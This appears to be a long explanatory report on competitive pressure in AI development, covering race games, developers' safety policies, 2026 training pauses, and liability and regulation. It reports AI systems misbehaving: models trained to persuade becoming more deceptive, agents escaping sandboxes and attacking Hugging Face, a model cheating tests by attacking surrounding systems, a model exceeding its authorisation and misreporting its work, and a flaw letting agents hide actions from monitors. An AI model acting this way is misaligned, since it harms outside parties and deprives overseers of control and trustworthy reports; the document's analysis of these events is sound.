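The finding in the paper's title comes from a later search through 2,888 decisions by 338 people from 172 pairs. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing unsafe by about a third. The evidence is weak because the result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, the pattern disappears and may reverse.

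The rival's last move was a better predictor. When a player had just chosen safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe. People match each other similarly in many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, which makes this result easier to believe. But each choice depends on everything that came before it, so these figures don't show that one unsafe move causes the next.

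The experiment is weak evidence of how often real laboratories would take risks. Its players were anonymous individuals competing for small sums, while a laboratory has a board, employees, regulators and a reputation. A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the main fear about AI is that one developer's risk-taking will hurt everyone. Companies also watch each other closely, so the habit of matching a rival is more likely to carry over, and it could spread caution as well as recklessness.

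### Language models that compete for an audience

Competition could also affect the AI systems themselves. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), whose title Language Log traced to Alexander's essay, Batu El and James Zou trained two small open language models to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. Another language model played the customers, voters and readers, and chose between competing texts. El and Zou then trained the models on the texts that won. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

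The models became more persuasive and less honest, even though they had instructions to stay truthful. In the paper's main results, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The last figure means that disinformation nearly tripled, but how serious that is depends on how common it was to begin with.

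The result fits Alexander's pattern, because if two rival companies both train their models this way, the advantage cancels out and the extra deception remains. But the experiment doesn't show that competition between companies is necessary for the deception, because a monopolist who wanted to sell more could train a model the same way.

The mechanism probably exists in real laboratories, since they use people's ratings to train their models. Training rewards whatever the audience likes, so deception can arise without anyone choosing it. It is much harder to infer how large the effect would be. The audience was simulated, and human customers may be harder to fool or may stop buying from a company that has misled them. Large developers also train their models against deception and test for it, which these small models' training didn't include. And a more deceptive sales pitch is far less harmful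 than the catastrophes in the race models.

### Which game the AI race is

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a normal AGI programme and a faster, riskier one. If being first is worth more than the added risk, each country has a reason to choose the faster programme regardless of what the other does, though both might be better off if both went slower. If the risk outweighs the advantage, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that one of the two will certainly build AGI, so it covers how fast to build it, not whether to build it.

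*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, models two rivals who can each choose whether to build superintelligent AI. It argues that if the risk of disaster is high enough, each would rather not build it as long as the other doesn't, which makes the race a stag hunt. How high the risk must be depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with how good winning would be. The risk has to exceed 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equally large.

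The table extends this reasoning to all three games. Winning is worth 10 to a rival, losing to a safe AI is worth −2, and a disaster is worth −90. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. If neither builds, both get 0.

| Risk of disaster | Only this rival builds | Both build | Only the other builds | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.0 | 2.1 | −3.8 | Deadlock |
| 7% | 3.0 | −2.6 | −8.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
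| 20% | −10.0 | −14.8 | −19.6 | Stag hunt |

The payoffs are the same in every row, so two rivals who disagree only about the risk of disaster can be playing different games. On these figures, the race is a deadlock when the risk is below about 4%, a prisoner's dilemma between there and 10%, and a stag hunt above 10%. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. They might then be in a stag hunt, but only if they also think a disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. A commenter on the essay suggests that the head of an AI lab might see winning as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever, in which case the risk would have to be much higher before the race became a stag hunt.

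Some people think the AI race is a deadlock in the game-theory sense, meaning that developers would rather race than all slow down, so they aren't trapped. In this view, most executives want ordinary things like profit and market share, and they already have good reason to be careful because a disaster would kill them and their families too. They go fast because they think the risk is smaller, or the benefits larger, than their critics do. If so, the disagreement is about facts and values, and an agreement between rivals would not settle it.

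This objection is serious because some developers and investors clearly believe it. But a developer that fears for its own life can still take too much risk. If its rivals already create a 20% risk of disaster, and hurrying would raise that to 21% while doubling its chance of winning, it weighs the doubled chance against one percentage point of added risk. Its rivals can reason the same way, and the added risks accumulate. The developer also has little commercial reason to count the harm to billions of people who have no stake in the company.

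The objection is also stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay. Few people who run AI companies want a permanent ban, even among those who worry most about disaster, but many might want another year or two for safety testing if their rivals took it too. In the first row of the table, the rivals prefer racing to never building. If a joint delay cut the risk from 2% to 1% and changed nothing else, each would get about 3.1 if both delayed, compared with 2.1 if both raced. But one that raced while the other waited would still get 8.0. The same two rivals are therefore in a deadlock over a ban and a prisoner's dilemma over a delay, so which game the AI race is depends on what the parties would be agreeing to.

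For a particular proposal, the games predict different behaviour. In a stag hunt, a developer slows down once it can see that its rivals have slowed down, even without a penalty for carrying on. In a prisoner's dilemma, it carries on but supports a rule with penalties that would bind every developer. In a deadlock, it carries on and opposes the rule. The most useful evidence would therefore be what a developer does when its rivals have verifiably paused. The next best, as with polluting firms, is whether it backs a binding rule that would cost it a lot.

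Company leaders' remarks so far don't establish whether the AI race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei said he would prefer that. If they meant it, they aren't in a deadlock, where each would rather have everyone race than have everyone pause. Fudenberg and Koh take the remarks to mean that each would slow down if the other did, as in a stag hunt. But players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer a joint pause to a joint race, even though each is tempted to break the pause. Amodei also doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement, which fits either game, since he might fear that his rivals would cheat because they were tempted to or because they didn't trust him.

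Support for such a rule is most convincing from a company that is behind, because it would have to give up its chance of catching up. A leader may only want to freeze the race while it is ahead. Rivals may also have different incentives. If two developers would stop together but a third prefers to race whatever they do, assurances between the first two won't be enough, and somebody will have to restrain the third or change what it gains by racing.

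## How competition has affected AI developers' safety decisions

In the race models, a developer takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind, and more when it has a lead or can see its rivals slowing down. The leading companies' decisions since 2025 provide a rough test of this prediction. Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety policies under which their restraint may depend on what rivals do. But in the summer of 2026, each stopped some of its training, apparently without waiting for the other.

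### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its precautions fell behind its progress, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company dropped that promise in February 2026, citing a collective action problem in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argued that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

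Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that any developer whose AI can do the work of large research teams show that even attackers backed by a leading state couldn't steal or use that AI to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, full records of its AI development, and published risk reports with outside review. It says it can't guarantee on its own how safe such advanced AI will be.

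An appendix explains when Anthropic will still delay for safety. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it can match them. If one competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will try to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

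The promise to wait while ahead is close to the leader's best strategy in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which is to take as much precaution as its lead allows. The promise to match careful rivals is a conditional commitment. Neither promise applies when rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless, which is when a race is most dangerous. If every developer adopted the same appendix, they could all be careful because the others were, or all be careless because nobody had strong evidence about anyone else.

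Anthropic's change of policy shows that the company expects pressure from rivals. It is weaker evidence that rivals had already forced the change, since Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". There was also another reason for the change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, notes that the old policy rewarded the company for not noticing danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly measures or even a pause.

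That problem was becoming urgent. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote in a log of its policy changes that it was getting harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. A promise that had barely constrained the company so far might soon have restricted it much more. The timing is consistent with either a sincere worry about careless rivals or a wish to escape the restriction.

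The old promise may also have been less firm than it sounded. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to think Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that the company was to blame for this impression. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. The company gave up an obligation, so what it does now depends more on its judgment at the time.

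### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

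The conditions make the clause much narrower than a right to copy the least careful rival. But several developers could each relax their safeguards because the added risk was supposedly small, and these risks would add up. Standards can also keep falling if each developer stays only a little more careful than the least careful one.

So far the worry is about what the clause allows. In its statements about safeguards in August and September 2026, OpenAI tightened its requirements and didn't invoke the clause.

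The evidence on shortened testing is more direct but more limited. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since it released GPT-4 in 2023. Some testers told the Financial Times that they had once had months to examine a model and now had days. Competition is a plausible cause, since longer testing delays a model's release. But OpenAI was automating many of its tests, so a shorter review could still cover a lot. The reports also don't establish how many problems the testers missed.

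There is some evidence that the tests had gaps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model built to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design better tests. More time with the old tests might not have helped, partly because nobody had thought of the right ones.

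### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI agents had gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for success. The table shows the main pauses, including a later one at OpenAI after another agent gained limited internet access in September.

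| Developer | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer in some cases |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, until 1 October |

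OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's decision to slow development to a break-in by its agents and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research computers and expand its monitoring, which it says brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone costs about $20 in computing for every $100 spent running the monitored models.

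Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own rules required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. Although OpenAI announced soon afterwards that it was rewriting these rules, it followed them in this case despite the delay.

On 14 August Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later OpenAI announced its pause, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as diverging. Around the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that it had paused too. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, most of the work had resumed by then, but some high-risk training still had to wait for a manual review or a better monitoring tool.

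Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, dates Anthropic's pause to the weeks after incidents that came to light in late July. The pause was therefore probably under way, at least in part, when Anthropic said it had no need to pause its most capable models. Both accounts can be true, because a developer can pause some risky training without stopping work on a model. But a rival who relied on Anthropic's statement would have had a poor idea of what the company was doing.

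OpenAI also began restricting its models before it told the public. Each company therefore seems to have acted without assurance that the other would, which would be surprising if only fear of its rival had kept it from pausing. The simplest explanation is that a short pause was in each company's own interest after its agents had broken into other people's systems.

Neither company stopped altogether. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued. Astra went on sale on 3 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI said it would slow the model down. Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5.1, the same week. The LessWrong essay *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* argues that Anthropic had probably finished training it well before, and that the pause in higher-risk training was the expensive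 part.

### Whether the pauses were long enough

The delay seems to have improved Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a simulated test with very hard or impossible hacking tasks, where a model could cheat by attacking the systems around the test. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The tests were OpenAI's own and ran without the usual cyber safeguards, and some of the improvement came from work that began before the delay.

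OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August under new security requirements, but had to pause again about three weeks later. During the September pause, it set teams of AI agents to break out of the restricted environments on its research computers. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services let agents escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it found no easy way for agents to do this without its monitors detecting them.

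These weaknesses had survived the security work in August. Competition may have made OpenAI resume too soon, or the problem may be hard enough that a company thinks it has finished when it hasn't. The September pause was shorter than the first one, though it covered more. In a review earlier in the year, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

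Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that developers should take enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than aim for a fixed delay. That makes sense, but it leaves the company to decide when it has met the standard, while each further week of delay puts it at a competitive disadvantage.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests.

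OpenAI's decision to give up a finished product was a larger sacrifice than a two-week pause, so it is probably the best single piece of evidence that competition doesn't always override safety. But these faults would also have bothered customers, because a business can't hand work to an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. As with Alexander's coffee plantation, competition favours safety that customers can see. The decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that pleased customers but endangered other people.

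Cancelling a release also does less to slow the race than stopping development would, because a company can still learn from the model and build a better one. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but described an "extremely high bar" when talking about models it ships to users.

Meta is a weaker example because the evidence is a remark by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but his remark is little evidence of how long the delay was or whether Meta would have needed the time anyway.

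### What made restraint affordable

A pause is evidence against a trap only if it cost the company more than the company itself gained.

The direct cost was small for companies of this size, and the lost time probably mattered more. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the break-in. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip costs $2 an hour to run, 100,000 cost $4.8 million a day, so the investigation used about as much computing as one to three days of such a run. Leaving all of them idle for two weeks would have wasted about $67 million, but OpenAI could use some of its computers for other work.

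A lead over its rivals may also have made it easier for OpenAI to wait. It was about to release what its president called a "generational leap", and a company in that position risks less by waiting a few weeks. If that is why OpenAI waited, it may not do so again once a rival catches up.

The benefits to the companies were large. An agent that attacks outsiders can expose its developer to lawsuits, official investigations and new laws. Both companies were also preparing to go public, which gave them a reason to hurry, since investors like growth, but also a reason to avoid another scandal.

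The risk of losing staff also gives developers a reason for restraint. OpenAI's head of safety systems, its chief futurist and a former leader of its AI safety teams had all recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety group Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused. Few people can do this work, so those who care about safety have some power over their employer. They would lose much of that power if AI could do their jobs, which is one way Alexander's forecast about technology could come true.

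The companies' own explanations don't show which of these reasons mattered most. Forkast quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that getting AI safety right is "more important than any company's momentum". He would have reason to say so whether the pause came from principle, fear of regulators or worry about the share sale. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise calls for the same caution, because a company that wants fewer obligations has reason to cite pressure from its rivals.

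A better test, as with polluting firms, is whether a developer supports a binding rule that would burden it heavily. Around the time of its pause, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor their most advanced models for possible serious incidents during training and testing, according to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*. This request is consistent with OpenAI wanting to be careful without being undercut by careless rivals. But OpenAI had just built such monitoring for itself, so the rule would mainly burden developers that hadn't. Support for a rule that forced OpenAI to delay its next model would be much more convincing.

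### What survival pressure would look like

A developer is under survival pressure if restraint would drive away so many customers, investors or researchers that it could no longer build leading models. It faces temptation if restraint would only reduce its earnings or move it from first place to third.

The pressure depends on how long the pause lasts. A developer that takes in $4 billion a month, spends $5 billion and has $24 billion in the bank would run out of money in two years. If a short pause permanently cost it 5% of its revenue, the money would last 20 months, and the developer could survive the pause. But if a long pause cut its remaining revenue by 10% every month, the money would run out in the tenth month, and investors might refuse to lend more well before then.

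OpenAI paused twice, cancelled a release and then resumed training, so a large developer can survive pauses of a few weeks. Nobody has tested the effect of a year-long pause. A smaller company with less money might not survive a pause of even a few months, though nobody has yet identified a leading developer that failed because it was careful.

It is also too early to tell whether rivals gained from the pauses. Models released in September had mostly finished training before the pauses, so any lost ground would appear in models released months later. Even then, the effect of the pauses would be hard to separate from everything else that affects a company's progress. Because OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down the same summer, each probably lost less ground to the other than to developers that kept going.

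### What 272 experts expected

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, before any of these pauses. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to develop and deploy AI, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

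Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%).

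That figure fell to 7% on the assumption that companies and governments would take practical, cost-effective measures. Five other risks, including weapons and the concentration of power, stayed above 10% even with those measures. The experts may have thought racing was easier to control than those risks. But the survey didn't specify the measures, so the experts may have imagined different ones, ranging from a few voluntary standards to a treaty.

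Saeri and colleagues interpret the results as a sign of collective action problems, because a developer that slows down loses ground to competitors while society gets most of the benefit. They also note that the experts gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks, although users and the public were the most exposed. Their interpretation of the ratings supports the idea that developers have too little reason to be careful, but they didn't study how companies make decisions.

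The probabilities deserve caution. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, so they may worry more than other experts. They rated only the risks they knew about, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with a good forecasting record do. When the whole panel chose its top three concerns from all 24 risks, competitive dynamics wasn't among the five most common choices.

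The categories also overlap. If a company rushed out an AI that then helped someone build a weapon, an expert could count the disaster under racing, dangerous capabilities or weapons, so the 16.6% can't simply be added to the other figures. The overlap also means that the 16.6% isn't an estimate of how many disasters ending the race would prevent, since some of the same systems might still cause harm later.

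## Whether liability, audits and existing law can correct AI developers' incentives

The 272 experts thought racing would be much less dangerous if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective measures. Several such measures already exist in other industries, where courts make companies pay for damage, auditors check their claims, and regulators punish those that mislead the public. If these also worked on AI developers, developers would lose more from carelessness than they gained, and nobody would have to invent a new institution.

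### The case that familiar tools are enough

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and over decades. A new method has to become a product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. In a talk with the same title, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products. A hospital that buys an AI system, for example, has to connect it to patients' records, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Laws and caution slow adoption further where mistakes can be fatal.

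If harm comes mostly from use, it should arrive gradually too, and people can learn from small accidents before large ones happen. In a later post, *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no level of capability will bring sudden effects.

Some writers see racing as an old problem that regulators can handle one industry at a time. Self-driving cars fit this view well, because the careless companies lost out without any agreement between rivals. One of Uber's cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and the company later sold its self-driving programme. Cruise lost its California permit after an accident in 2023 and later closed its taxi service, while the more cautious Waymo expanded.

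For larger dangers, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage and recover from it. Better-protected hospital computers, for example, help against any attacker, human or AI. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against drastic measures, such as letting only a few trusted companies build advanced AI, because these would concentrate power and do harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. But they don't oppose regulation in general. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

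OpenAI's leaders have made a similar case, comparing AI safeguards to better roads and seat belt laws, which made cars safer without stopping people from driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That is true of cars, but American car makers did not have to fit seat belts until 1968, when more than 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads. The country could tolerate learning so slowly because no single crash could do very much damage.

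### Harms that leave no time to learn

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. Slow adoption of AI products is also little comfort if the harm comes from developing AI, because development doesn't require customers.

The break-in that led OpenAI to pause its training in 2026 was a harm of this kind. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes how hundreds of AI agents, running on experimental models, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days in July. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

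In another respect, the incident supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The damage was limited, the developer paused, and officials began to investigate, which is how learning from small accidents should work. This can work for AI only if enough warnings come before a disaster and people can act on each one before the next model is released. By the time California sued OpenAI, four months after the attack, the company was already selling a more capable model.

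Some harms, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI, might also leave no chance to correct the mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a permanent loss of control very unlikely, and if they are right, liability, audits and existing law need only some strengthening. But if they are wrong, a court could do nothing after control was lost, so the threat of a lawsuit has to deter developers beforehand.

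### Where liability stops working

Suppose a precaution costs a developer $3 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. It prevents $10 billion of harm on average, so society should want it. But a developer with only $100 billion can't lose more than that, however large the damages. The precaution saves the developer an average of 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, which is less than it costs, so the developer declines it.

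Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) cites the legal scholar Steven Shavell, who explained that parties ignore any liability beyond what they can pay. In general,

saving to the firm = cut in probability × the smaller of the harm and what the firm can lose

With these figures, the firm needs at least $300 billion at stake before it pays for the precaution. Shareholders can lose the whole market value of their company, so Google's parent company, worth trillions, would have reason to pay, but a rival worth less than $300 billion would not. Even the largest company could limit its losses by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. Victims might also fail to prove what caused the harm, and if they won only half the time, the firm would need $600 billion at stake.

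Liability works much better for smaller accidents. If a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point, it reduces the firm's expected liability by $100 million, so the firm pays for the precaution. Like Pigou's tax, liability also falls on careless rivals, which reduces the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

### Insurance, punitive damages and prior approval

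One remedy is to make developers buy liability insurance, because an insurer would charge a careless developer more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers a liability of about $20 billion, most or all of which insurers could feasibly cover. In the example, that would raise the amount at stake from $100 billion to $120 billion and the saving from $1 billion to $1.2 billion, which is still too little to change the firm's decision. The insurance would have to cover $200 billion to do that.

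Insurers can also inspect and advise their customers. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes liability rules for AI modeled on those for nuclear power. Developers would have to carry insurance and pay for catastrophic accidents and near misses, up to a limit, even if nobody proved negligence. In the US, nuclear operators also promise to contribute to a shared fund after an accident at anyone's plant, which gives each a reason to care about the others' safety. If five AI developers shared a $100 billion fund equally, each could owe up to $20 billion for a rival's accident. The drawback of limiting liability is that the public bears any harm above the limit.

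The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for small accidents that could have been disasters. In the example, the firm's incentive to take the precaution falls $2 billion short. If the precaution also cuts the chance of a $10 million accident by ten percentage points, a court would have to charge $20 billion for each such accident to make up the difference. That is 2,000 times the damage, and the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation are constitutional. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that such awards would be a noisy signal, since courts and juries would have to estimate how closely an accident was related to a disaster.

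*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk. If the fee matched the expected harm, the precaution would save the firm $10 billion in fees, so the firm would pay for it without waiting for an accident. But if experts underestimated the benefit and thought the precaution cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would save the firm only $1 billion, and the firm would decline again. The government also could not compensate anyone for human extinction.

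Prior approval doesn't depend on what a firm can pay in damages, because the regulator forbids the firm to go ahead until it has taken the precaution. Its drawbacks are delay and the regulator's mistakes. For example, if the precaution actually cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, a regulator that requires it makes the firm spend $3 billion to prevent $1 billion of expected harm. Approval also has to come early enough. A regulator that checked models only before their release would have had no say over the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face.

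### What the law requires

The laws passed so far rely mostly on disclosure, incident reports and audits. They apply mainly to large developers.

| Law | Main requirement | Incentive it changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | Risk of large fines or of losing the European market |
| California's transparency law of 2025, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | A developer can no longer quietly ignore its own promises |
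| California's auditing laws of 2026 | Rules on who may audit AI and how | Favourable reports become harder to buy |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | Hiding an incident becomes an offence in itself |
| Illinois's law, with audits from 2028 | An independent audit every year | Someone is more likely to find a breach |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to withdraw it from the EU, and impose fines of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover. For a developer that takes in $4 billion a month, the maximum fine would be $1.44 billion. The size of the European market gives the rules influence abroad, as with California's car standards. But the rules apply to models placed on the European market, so they may not cover a model that an American developer uses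 only in its own laboratory.

The American fines are far smaller by comparison. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At the $4.8 million a day estimated earlier, a training run on 100,000 chips costs $1 million every five hours. These laws can still matter because the disclosures they require can help victims, insurers and customers.

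The company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor, which weakens the audit. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy on polluting factories in Gujarat, India. When auditors were randomly assigned to factories, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and subjected to spot checks, they were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard. The factories then polluted less. AI audits are harder because there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, but the same payment rules could apply.

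As of early December 2026, the US had no federal law requiring safeguards for frontier models. The accord that company leaders signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A task force that Trump created has ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

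Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, one of many proposals in Congress. The bill, introduced in June by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk". That power would cover experimental models, but the government could use it only if it found out about the danger in time. Other bills would make developers liable for hacking by AI agents, or pause advanced development until a new agency existed.

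*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Democrats won both houses in November and promise to act from January, but Trump could veto what they pass.

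### Enforcement under older laws

The first big cases rest on consumer protection and nuisance law, which existed long before AI. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers a whole community. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents.

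OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

California's unfair competition law sets penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so 80 incidents counted once each would cost at most $200,000. The state has also asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, which would matter far more. If the court agrees, it could impose much of what a new safety law would require, though only on one company and after years of argument.

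The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, is investigating the industry more widely. It opened its probe in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, and confirmed it on 30 September. In October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for information on safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. It then called Anthropic executives to testify. Infobae reports that by early November the FTC had taken no formal action against either company.

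The investigation has some effect even without a penalty. Anthropic has warned prospective investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that the records show AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. If so, a developer can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agents did.

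Much of this enforcement depends on showing deception, though, which gives developers a perverse incentive to promise less. The FTC looks for unfair or deceptive acts, as ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) explains, and California's lawyers compare OpenAI's practices with its public assurances. A company can reduce its legal risk by keeping its promises or by making fewer. California's transparency law limits the second option by requiring large developers to publish a framework and explain any changes to it. But the law leaves most of the content to the developer, so a modest framework is legally safer than an ambitious one.

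### When competition law forbids slowing down

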